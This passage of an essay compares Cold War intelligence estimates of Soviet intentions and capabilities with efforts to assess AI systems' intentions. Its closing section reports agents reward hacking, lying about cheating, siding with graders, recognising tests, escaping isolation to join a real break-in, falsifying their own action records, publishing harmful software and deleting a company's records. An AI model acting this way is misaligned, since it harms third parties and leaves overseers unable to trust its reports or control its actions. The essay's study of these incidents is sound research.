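Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler three times in September 1938 and told his Cabinet that Hitler "would not go back on his word once he had given it". Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and came to think of him as a friend. Reagan also gave weight to Soviet concessions, especially the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's acceptance of a 1987 treaty under which the Soviet Union gave up more medium-range missiles than the United States did.

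Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw no proof in the same treaty and withdrawal that the Soviet Union had abandoned its aggressive designs. American intelligence analysts treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical, intended to relieve a struggling economy and weaken support for Western rearmament, and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. All of these officials had seen what scholars would call costly signals, but they drew different conclusions from them.

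Yarhi-Milo concluded that her own thesis fitted the cases best. The behavior thesis explained some of what leaders did, and the capabilities thesis explained mainly what intelligence agencies did. She did not test whose judgments were right, which would have required establishing what German and Soviet leaders intended. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler ended in disaster but Reagan's trust in Gorbachev did not, so personal impressions can either mislead leaders or serve them well. Her findings show that officials may ignore or misread the information in costly signals, but they do not establish Rosato's view that such signals lack information.

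### The security dilemma

The calculation in the previous section mostly treated the chance of attack as fixed. In 1950 the scholar John Herz explained why it may not be, and named the problem the security dilemma. One country builds missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour sees the missiles but cannot tell why they were built, so it builds some too. The first country takes this as proof that the neighbour was hostile all along and builds more. Both countries are now less safe, although neither wanted a conflict.

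The earlier numbers show how this can reverse a decision. An attack costs 1,000 without preparation and 200 with it, and preparing costs 20.

| Decision | Chance of attack | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do not prepare | 5% | 50 |
| Prepare, and the rival does not react | 5% | 30 |
| Prepare, and the rival takes fright | 30% | 80 |

If the chance of attack stays at 5%, the country should prepare. If preparing raises the chance to 30%, the country spends 20 on defences and loses an average of 60 to attacks, and would have been better off doing nothing. The break-even point is 15%, so preparing is worthwhile if it less than triples the chance of attack.

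Preparation can also make an attack less likely. If the rival is looking for an easy victim, strong defences might cut the chance from 5% to 1%, and the average cost of preparing would fall to 22. Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who did most to develop Herz's idea, called the case of the frightened rival the spiral model and the case of the greedy one the deterrence model. The same missiles may provoke a frightened rival and deter a greedy one. To predict the missiles' effect, a planner must therefore judge what the rival wants, which planning against capabilities was meant to avoid.

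Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and both kinds of preparation look alike, because even a peaceful state then has reason to strike first. Before 1914 European strategists wrongly believed that the attacker had the advantage, and this belief helped drive Britain and Germany into an arms race. Trench warfare soon showed their mistake.

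When defending is easier and others can see that preparations are defensive, a country can protect itself without alarming anyone. Fixed fortifications, for example, can stop an invasion but can't be used to launch one. If building them raised the chance of attack from 5% to only 6%, the average loss from preparing would be 32, still well below 50. Rosato's point about the 1932 conference applies here, since few weapons are as clearly defensive as a concrete bunker. But planners can still choose the less threatening of two options without being able to separate offensive from defensive weapons perfectly.

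### When intentions deserve weight

With these numbers, a country should not prepare if the chance of attack is below 2.5%. If the chance is 22% or more, it should prepare however badly the rival reacts, because even a certain attack on a prepared country costs only 220. Between those figures, the right decision depends on how the rival would react, so evidence about its intentions is most useful there. The exact boundaries come from invented costs, but any similar set of costs would produce a middle range.

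Such evidence is less useful to a country that rearms slowly, because its rival's aims may change before its defences are ready. Arms cuts stay useful longer than other signals because they reduce what a rival can do as well as revealing something about what it wants. If Gorbachev had changed his mind in 1990, or hardliners had replaced him, the Soviet army would have needed time to move its divisions back into Eastern Europe, and Western governments could have watched it do so. In December 1988 those governments had only his announcement, but by late 1989 Soviet troops had begun to leave, and even officials who distrusted Gorbachev could count them.

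## How Cold War estimates erred in both directions

By 1989 Western governments had satellites that could photograph Soviet troops withdrawing, but in the 1950s American agencies had to infer Soviet strength from test flights, air shows and the floor area of factories. Their estimates of capabilities, like those of intentions, were therefore guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of more than ten.

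Sherman Kent ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the government's joint forecasts, known as National Intelligence Estimates. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) distinguished things that a Soviet official knew and Americans did not, such as how many Bison bombers the Soviet Union had, from things that nobody knew, such as how many it would have in five years. Nobody knew the future number because Soviet leaders might not have decided on it or might change their minds. A forecast of a rival's weapons is therefore partly a forecast of its decisions, even if it appears under the heading "capabilities".

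Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence at the time warrants, whether or not the danger later materializes. Someone who honestly reports a 10% risk of attack has not inflated the threat just because no attack comes.

### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the episode in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. Analysts worked out the size of the Bison factory from German wartime aerial photographs, then assumed that the Soviets used the floor space efficiently, ran two shifts, grew faster with practice and would soon open a second factory. In 1956 the agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviets would have 500 bombers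 able to reach the United States.

CIA economists who knew Soviet factory markings noticed that the tail numbers on Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory seemed to make Bisons in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed, so output was about half the official figure. By early 1960 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 135 heavy bombers by the middle of that year, roughly a quarter of the forecast, and even the Air Force accepted the number.

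### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November, according to Kaplan, the American agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. No solid evidence supported the figure of 500. Kaplan says Air Force intelligence took it from the failing bomber forecast and applied it to missiles.

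That same month a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither report, a secret study named after the committee's first chairman. The committee warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the bombers of Strategic Air Command, America's main nuclear force, on the ground. Its members could not have known how little evidence supported the official missile forecasts.

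Evidence against the forecast began to appear in 1958. By that summer, American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, followed by a long pause. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas ICBM, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the Soviets must have run many more. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country about to deploy 100 must have tested more than six. His reasoning was good, but it also implied that if there had been only six tests, the Soviets were not about to deploy 100 missiles. An inter-agency committee searched for the missing tests and found none, and over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

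Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. In June, CIA analysts who studied his claims accepted this one as fact. But in August a panel of scientists and officers advising Dulles counted 25 tests where it had expected 30 to 40, and concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace rather than rushing.

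The agencies adopted a lower forecast in February 1960. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from the State Department series Foreign Relations of the United States, they expected 140–200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. They based this figure partly on their view that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to deter an American attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and forecast 640 launchers for mid-1963, compared with the majority's 350–450.

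Even this forecast seemed too relaxed to many in Congress. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, had testified in January that the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do, not only what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, demanded to know why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that the agencies had also learned more about the Soviet programme. Under the doctrine of planning against capabilities, the change Gates described was a mistake. But considering intentions brought the forecast closer to the truth, though it was still far off.

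Meanwhile, American analysts could not find the missiles. By April 1960 an inter-agency group had examined about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. CIA analysts asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved, and calculated that a force of the predicted size could require up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce that someone should have noticed. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane, which ended the flights that had been photographing their territory.

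In August 1960 the agencies admitted, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that they could not positively identify any operational site outside the test range. They based their figures partly on "more general considerations", such as Soviet strategic ideas and manufacturing habits. Because they could not agree on one forecast, they included three.

Later that month the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Better pictures from the summer of 1961 showed that many suspected sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had already reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to 10–25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961),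 though the Air Force still thought there were about 50.

The table compares the forecasts with the CIA's later count. The mid-1961 figures for individual agencies come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
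| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 |

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND, wrote in his memoirs that intelligence agencies counted four Soviet ICBMs in 1961. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that extends the warning to AI, repeats the claim. The declassified 1961 estimates don't contain that figure, which comes from later CIA analysis.

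On 6 September 1961 the CIA's acting director, General Cabell, explained the error to the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*. He wrote that Soviet leaders had recognised that their first ICBM was extremely cumbersome and had chosen to deploy only a few while they developed a better one, although they could have deployed considerably more. So the agencies may have been roughly right about what Soviet industry could produce, but they misjudged how many missiles Soviet leaders had decided to deploy.

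The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that fear of the missile gap made the United States rush, which brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by perhaps five years. That figure is speculative, because Eisenhower had already made the ICBM a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik.

### Where the high figures came from

Analysts repeatedly treated production capacity as if it were production. In *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957), written before the first Soviet ICBM test, they judged that the Soviet Union had the industrial base and experience to manufacture its missiles in series, but that a shortage of electronic equipment would seriously limit output until about 1958. Nobody has shown that judgement to be wrong. But Air Force analysts then measured missile factories as they had measured the Bison plant, and again assumed that the Soviets would use the space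 efficiently and add more plants. Such a forecast is sound only if the government wants as many missiles as it can make.

Analysts filled the remaining gaps with a belief in Soviet hostility. Garthoff recalls in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history written for the CIA, that by mid-1946 American officials fully agreed that Soviet leaders believed in a historically destined conflict with the West. This did not settle whether the Soviets would start a war or how many weapons they would buy for one. Analysts estimated the number of weapons by listing the American targets the Soviets would want to destroy and calculating what they would need. They arrived at about 500 bombers, which matched the production forecast and so seemed to confirm it. When the bombers did not appear, most analysts kept the belief and applied the figure of 500 to missiles instead.

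The Air Force went furthest with this reasoning in the 1960 estimate. Its intelligence chief argued from Soviet "doctrine, history, and behavior" that Moscow would seek the power to force its will on the United States or destroy it. He was using his view of Soviet intentions to estimate a capability, while Air Force generals publicly cited the resulting number as evidence of how dangerous the Soviets were.

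Some intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command explained the lack of visible missiles as concealment, giving briefings in which the Soviets hid ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Concealment was possible, since the Soviet Union was very secretive and U-2s had photographed only part of it. But a search that finds nothing is still evidence against a large force. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the Soviets have one launch site or 20, and aircraft have photographed a tenth of the places where a site could be. The aircraft would miss a single site 90% of the time, but they would miss all of 20 randomly scattered sites only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Finding nothing should therefore cut the analyst's estimate of the chance of 20 sites from 50% to about 12%.

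An analyst who believes that the Soviets hide every site perfectly would leave the chance at 50%, however much film showed no sites. The Army's intelligence chief made a similar objection in 1960, writing that much of the direct evidence his colleagues had rejected as insufficient was negative evidence, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

Financial interests also affected the estimates. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for a large missile force of its own, and Lanphier's employer hoped to sell it the missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, produced the lowest figures. CIA officials discounted those figures partly because they suited the two services, and ended up further from the truth than if they had ignored the motive and checked the reasoning. Financial interests do not explain every high estimate,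 though. In February 1960 the State Department's intelligence office favoured the high end of the range for mid-1961, although the department bought no missiles.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strategic forces. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of their report. Team B was asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. They wrote that they had concentrated on what the Soviets were striving for and had not tried to assess the Soviets' chances of success.

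Team B also expected the Soviets to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was about 235. When it found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines that didn't rely on sound, it suggested that one might already be in service unseen. Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates proved wrong.

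Official forecasts could also be too high. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections in the 1970s said the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. It had 6,612 in 1990, when the American and Soviet governments exchanged figures for an arms treaty.

### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began carrying much more military equipment to Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which the agencies completed on 19 September, judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. It recognised that the Soviet Union could gain considerable military advantage by basing medium-range nuclear missiles on the island, but considered this incompatible with Soviet practice and policy as the agencies understood them. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed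 the missile sites.

Kent defended his staff in an article that the CIA kept secret for years. He wrote that before they finished the estimate, they had no report of missiles that should have changed their minds, and that an analyst could find support for almost any theory in the thousands of other reports from Cuba. So they considered how cautiously Soviet leaders had acted in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about Cuba, and concluded that a sensible Soviet government would see that putting missiles there was too risky. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", he wrote, and he took some comfort in the fact that Khrushchev had made one.

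That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the CIA's director, John McCone, objected to the conclusion the day after the estimate appeared. In *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, he suggested that missiles in Cuba would give Moscow such a valuable bargaining position elsewhere that it "might take an unexpected risk". McCone had no secret proof, but he had asked what Khrushchev stood to gain as well as what he stood to lose. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) notes that Kent's article describes many of the mental traps that new analysts learn about, and concludes that knowing about them is not enough.

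Kent also argued, rightly, against assuming the worst. An analyst who always predicts every bad thing an enemy could do will never fail to warn of a real threat, but readers will either stop listening or be frightened into a disastrous policy. However, his staff could have justified looking for missiles without predicting them, by telling readers how unlikely the deployment was. If they had put the chance at 10%, they could have called the deployment unlikely, and the chance would still have been four times the 2.5% at which preparation was worthwhile in the earlier example.

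### The Soviet build-up of the 1960s

Satellites made short-term forecasts much more accurate. In September 1961 the agencies predicted 75–125 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91. They could see the sites under construction and knew roughly how long they took to build. The agencies declined to give figures for later years, partly because they thought Soviet leaders themselves might not have decided how many to build.

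When American analysts did look further ahead, they expected Soviet restraint. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), they reported no evidence that the Soviets were trying to "outstrip or even match" American numbers of intercontinental weapons. Another estimate in *Foreign Relations of the United States* put the Soviet force at 205–235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964 and 250–350 a year later. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told an interviewer that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to compete. By 1970 the Soviets had about 1,300 ICBM launchers, and the United States had 1,054. A publication of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, lists this unexpected growth among the reasons officials began to find the estimates problematic in the mid-1960s.

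Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, made the underestimates famous in two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces, published by secretaries of defense in the 1960s, with what the Soviets later deployed. In 42 of them, even the top of the forecast range was too low. Wohlstetter argued that American officials did not always exaggerate. He had himself relied on exaggerated figures during the missile gap, when he warned that Strategic Air Command was dangerously vulnerable.

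The argument was still going in 2019, when Arms Control Today published *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate*. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had answered Wohlstetter in 1975, argues that Wohlstetter picked the measure that suited him. He says officials in the Johnson and Nixon administrations regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the number of warheads each could carry, and that the United States was well ahead in total missile warheads. Gregory Jones, who supplied many of Wohlstetter's figures, replies that Wohlstetter wanted to inform policy and never wrote in those articles that American defense spending was too low.

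The launcher forecasts were still wrong even if Warnke's point is accepted, and Jones does not answer the charge about accuracy and warheads. The same officials could underestimate one part of a capability and overestimate another, so whether they inflated the threat overall depends on how much each part matters. Accuracy, for example, matters less for destroying a city than for hitting a hardened silo.

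### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's intelligence office dissented on the nuclear question. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

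Analysts had good reasons to distrust Saddam Hussein. He had used chemical weapons, and after the 1991 war inspectors discovered that his nuclear programme was much further advanced than the agencies had realised. Having underestimated him once, they were determined not to do so again. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA took them for parts of centrifuges to enrich uranium. Energy Department specialists correctly thought they were for artillery rockets, which Iraq already made from similar tubes. A Senate committee later found that analysts had all presumed Iraq had weapons programmes, so they treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down evidence to the contrary.

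The analysts were partly right about what Saddam wanted. The Survey Group believed that he hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. But he could want weapons without having them, and the analysts relied on their view of his aims to decide what factories and stockpiles he had, much as Air Force officers had done with the Soviet Union in 1960.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked that the agencies estimate both the largest ICBM force the Soviet Union could have in mid-1961 and the force it probably had. The gap between the two figures, which a single range of 140–200 hid, would have shown readers how much of the forecast rested on a view of Soviet decisions. With separate figures, analysts could also have seen which judgement needed correcting when the satellite photographs arrived.

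Capabilities can never be fully separated from intentions, because the largest force a government could build depends on how much else it is willing to give up. This is why the agencies in 1957 had one date for an ordinary programme and another for a rush. Separating the two also doesn't prevent mistakes. The Cuba estimate set out what Moscow could gain from missiles on the island, then separately judged that Moscow was unlikely to send them. The second judgement was wrong, but because it was stated separately, McCone could find the sentence he disagreed with and challenge it the next day.

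These cases cannot show that agencies exaggerate more often than they underestimate, because people remember estimates that were badly wrong about something important, and accurate ones rarely get a name. In February 1960, the analysts who forecast 140–200 ICBMs also forecast, in the same document, 250 launchers for medium-range missiles by mid-1961. That forecast was close to the September 1961 estimate of 250–300, but it is rarely discussed.

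Kent says the agencies produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year, or more than a thousand over two decades, and scoring them all would be hard. Abbot Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, admitted that when audiences asked him for the agencies' score, his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing". If analysts call an event unlikely and it happens, they may have been wrong or unlucky, and only a large set of similar judgements can show which. Even a large set may provide less evidence than its size suggests. Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts covered overlapping years of the same few programmes, so one mistaken belief about Soviet plans could spoil dozens of them.

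The agencies did try to assess their past estimates. Marchio (2016), in *How good is your batting average?*, describes early "post-mortems", which covered important estimates and aimed to find the biggest gaps in the agencies' knowledge. In the CIA's *1967's Estimative Record*, reviewers assessed that year's judgements five years later. They left out minor judgements and those they could not readily evaluate, and conceded that they were bound to grade the rest subjectively.

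## What stands in for intention in an AI system, and what tests of it show

Khrushchev knew whether he meant to send missiles to Cuba, even if the CIA did not. But there may be no fact about what an AI model intends. Assessors therefore use substitutes for intention, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### What could count as an intention

The most obvious substitute for intention is a stated goal. When a user tells an agent to repair a program, its actions usually make sense as attempts to do so. Many agents also write out their intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they act, and it often contains something that reads like a plan.

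An agent that works for a long time without supervision may gradually move away from the goal its users set, as Arike, Donoway and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Models also give false accounts of what they have done. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer-security tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

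Training can also produce a goal that nobody stated. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. While the coin stayed there, running right and seeking the coin earned the same score, so the developers could not tell from the score which the program had learned.

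A similar worry for language models is reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, even when its developers or users want something else. ("Believes" here means only that the model answers and acts as if something were true.) Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a desire for a high score on the current task is only one of several motivations that training might plausibly instil, and that the others carry different risks.

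Assessors can measure a model's propensity to do something by counting how often it does it, without a theory about its goals. A family could measure the locksmith's propensity to steal by leaving its door unlocked on a hundred evenings and counting how often she came in to steal. Nobody tests neighbours or nuclear powers this way, but testers can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times.

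Some people think it is a mistake to talk about an AI system's intentions. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests that even "values" may be a misleading metaphor borrowed from human psychology. It argues that simple test scenarios do not predict what models will do in real use, because their behavior depends so much on context. On this view, testers should measure behavior in realistic settings instead of looking for general values.

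That is a good reason not to infer a lasting aim from one strange transcript. But Højmark and colleagues found that some tendencies do appear across many settings, and certain incidents are hard to describe without words such as "knowingly". *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to avoid detection, and 25 cases involve both. The Decoder reported that METR called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents, putting the word in quotation marks.

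Singer's formula applies to an AI system whether or not the system literally has intentions, as long as the formula's second factor is the probability that the system will do something harmful.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the safety-testing company Gray Swan began publishing such probabilities for a minor kind of misbehavior called reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the job as intended. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated in this way on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes this case and says the company ran each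 variant of a scenario five times.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. But the developer is a poor predictor of how often a particular model cheats, because two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

Deleting a colleague's file is far from catastrophic. Cawley (2026) quotes the argument for taking it seriously in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, meaning problems where the stakes are higher. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence for this from experiments in which training a model to cheat made it misbehave in situations unlike those it had trained on. The 0.8% rate is not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would do something disastrous, because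 Gray Swan did not measure that. But at that rate it would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 tasks like these, which is not negligible for an agent in heavy use.

A single model's rates also change with the setting. Its output depends on its input as well as its weights, and training may have rewarded different habits in different kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but reason about the grader when a task resembles its training exercises. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks.

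Instructions strongly affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheats would fail. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it sees its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated as well. On a fresh problem with no teammates' answers to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had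 seen an empty record. Testing these models one at a time would therefore have measured a real propensity but poorly predicted how they behave in a team.

Testers can also miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses planted opportunities to cheat that a program can check automatically, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating show what its detection tool found and should not be read as absolute claims about any model. Cold War analysts searching for missile sites could also miss what they were looking for.

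### Whether models side with their graders

Counting how often a model cheats does not show why it cheats. An agent that deletes a colleague's file may be reward-seeking, or it may have misunderstood the task. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed an experiment to test for reward-seeking directly. When a grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way, so the researchers had to make a model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

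The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded double quotation marks in code, while company leaders wanted single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, so neither copy had an example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the style that the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the leaders'.

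The documents had to describe both parties because, in early trials that described only one, models inferred that the other must want the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, the users or the company's leaders. The method identified the right party in most tests, though the model trained to please users leaned towards the grader in three of the four tests.

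They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. When the documents set users against company leaders instead, the results changed much less over training, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

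Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
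| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the early version and by 78 in the late version, where it ranged from 9% to 87%. Before it trained on any documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Its rate fell to 9% when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, even though they also said that the company's leaders preferred a finished task. A developer who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

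The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. In both cases, training in one kind of cheating had made the model more responsive to the grader on a question of style unrelated to cheating.

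This is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like an unstated goal, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The o3 versions were also not the product OpenAI released. The method does not reveal why a model sides with the grader. The measurement would be the same whether the model pursued only a high score or sought high scores to protect some other aim from being trained away.

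### Models that recognise tests

The researchers used documents to tell each model what the grader wanted, rather than stating it in the model's instructions, partly because a capable model might recognize such an instruction as a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change the behavior the test is meant to measure.

Højmark and colleagues give examples, which they selected for clarity. One model passed a test for reward-seeking by siding with the users, but it reasoned that it should do so because graders would reward that choice. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leaders.

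Models often reason about graders in writing. On tests designed to bring this out, the early and late versions of o3 did so in 30–32% of transcripts. Models can also represent a grader internally without writing about it. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training scores fell, so the pattern was affecting what the model did.

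Awareness of being graded may also weaken attempts to fix a model. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims. They found that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders.

In the summer of 2026, several models did real damage while their written reasoning described the situation as a test, even though the findings above give reason to expect that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

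### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents' main apparent motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Early reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The investigators, working for METR, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, a flaw that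 affects an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the break-in as outside their assignment. They joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small trials. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is mildly reassuring about motive, but people use the same records, and a false entry can mislead them even if it was meant for the scorer.

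The evidence for these motives is mostly what the agents wrote. This was far more than the three investigators could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents involved had run on that same model, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The investigators had no access to that model, so they could not change its circumstances to see whether it behaved differently. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions.

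Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. In each, a Claude model was told in the instructions for an exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records.

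At first Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had regularly described the internet as part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement. It regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

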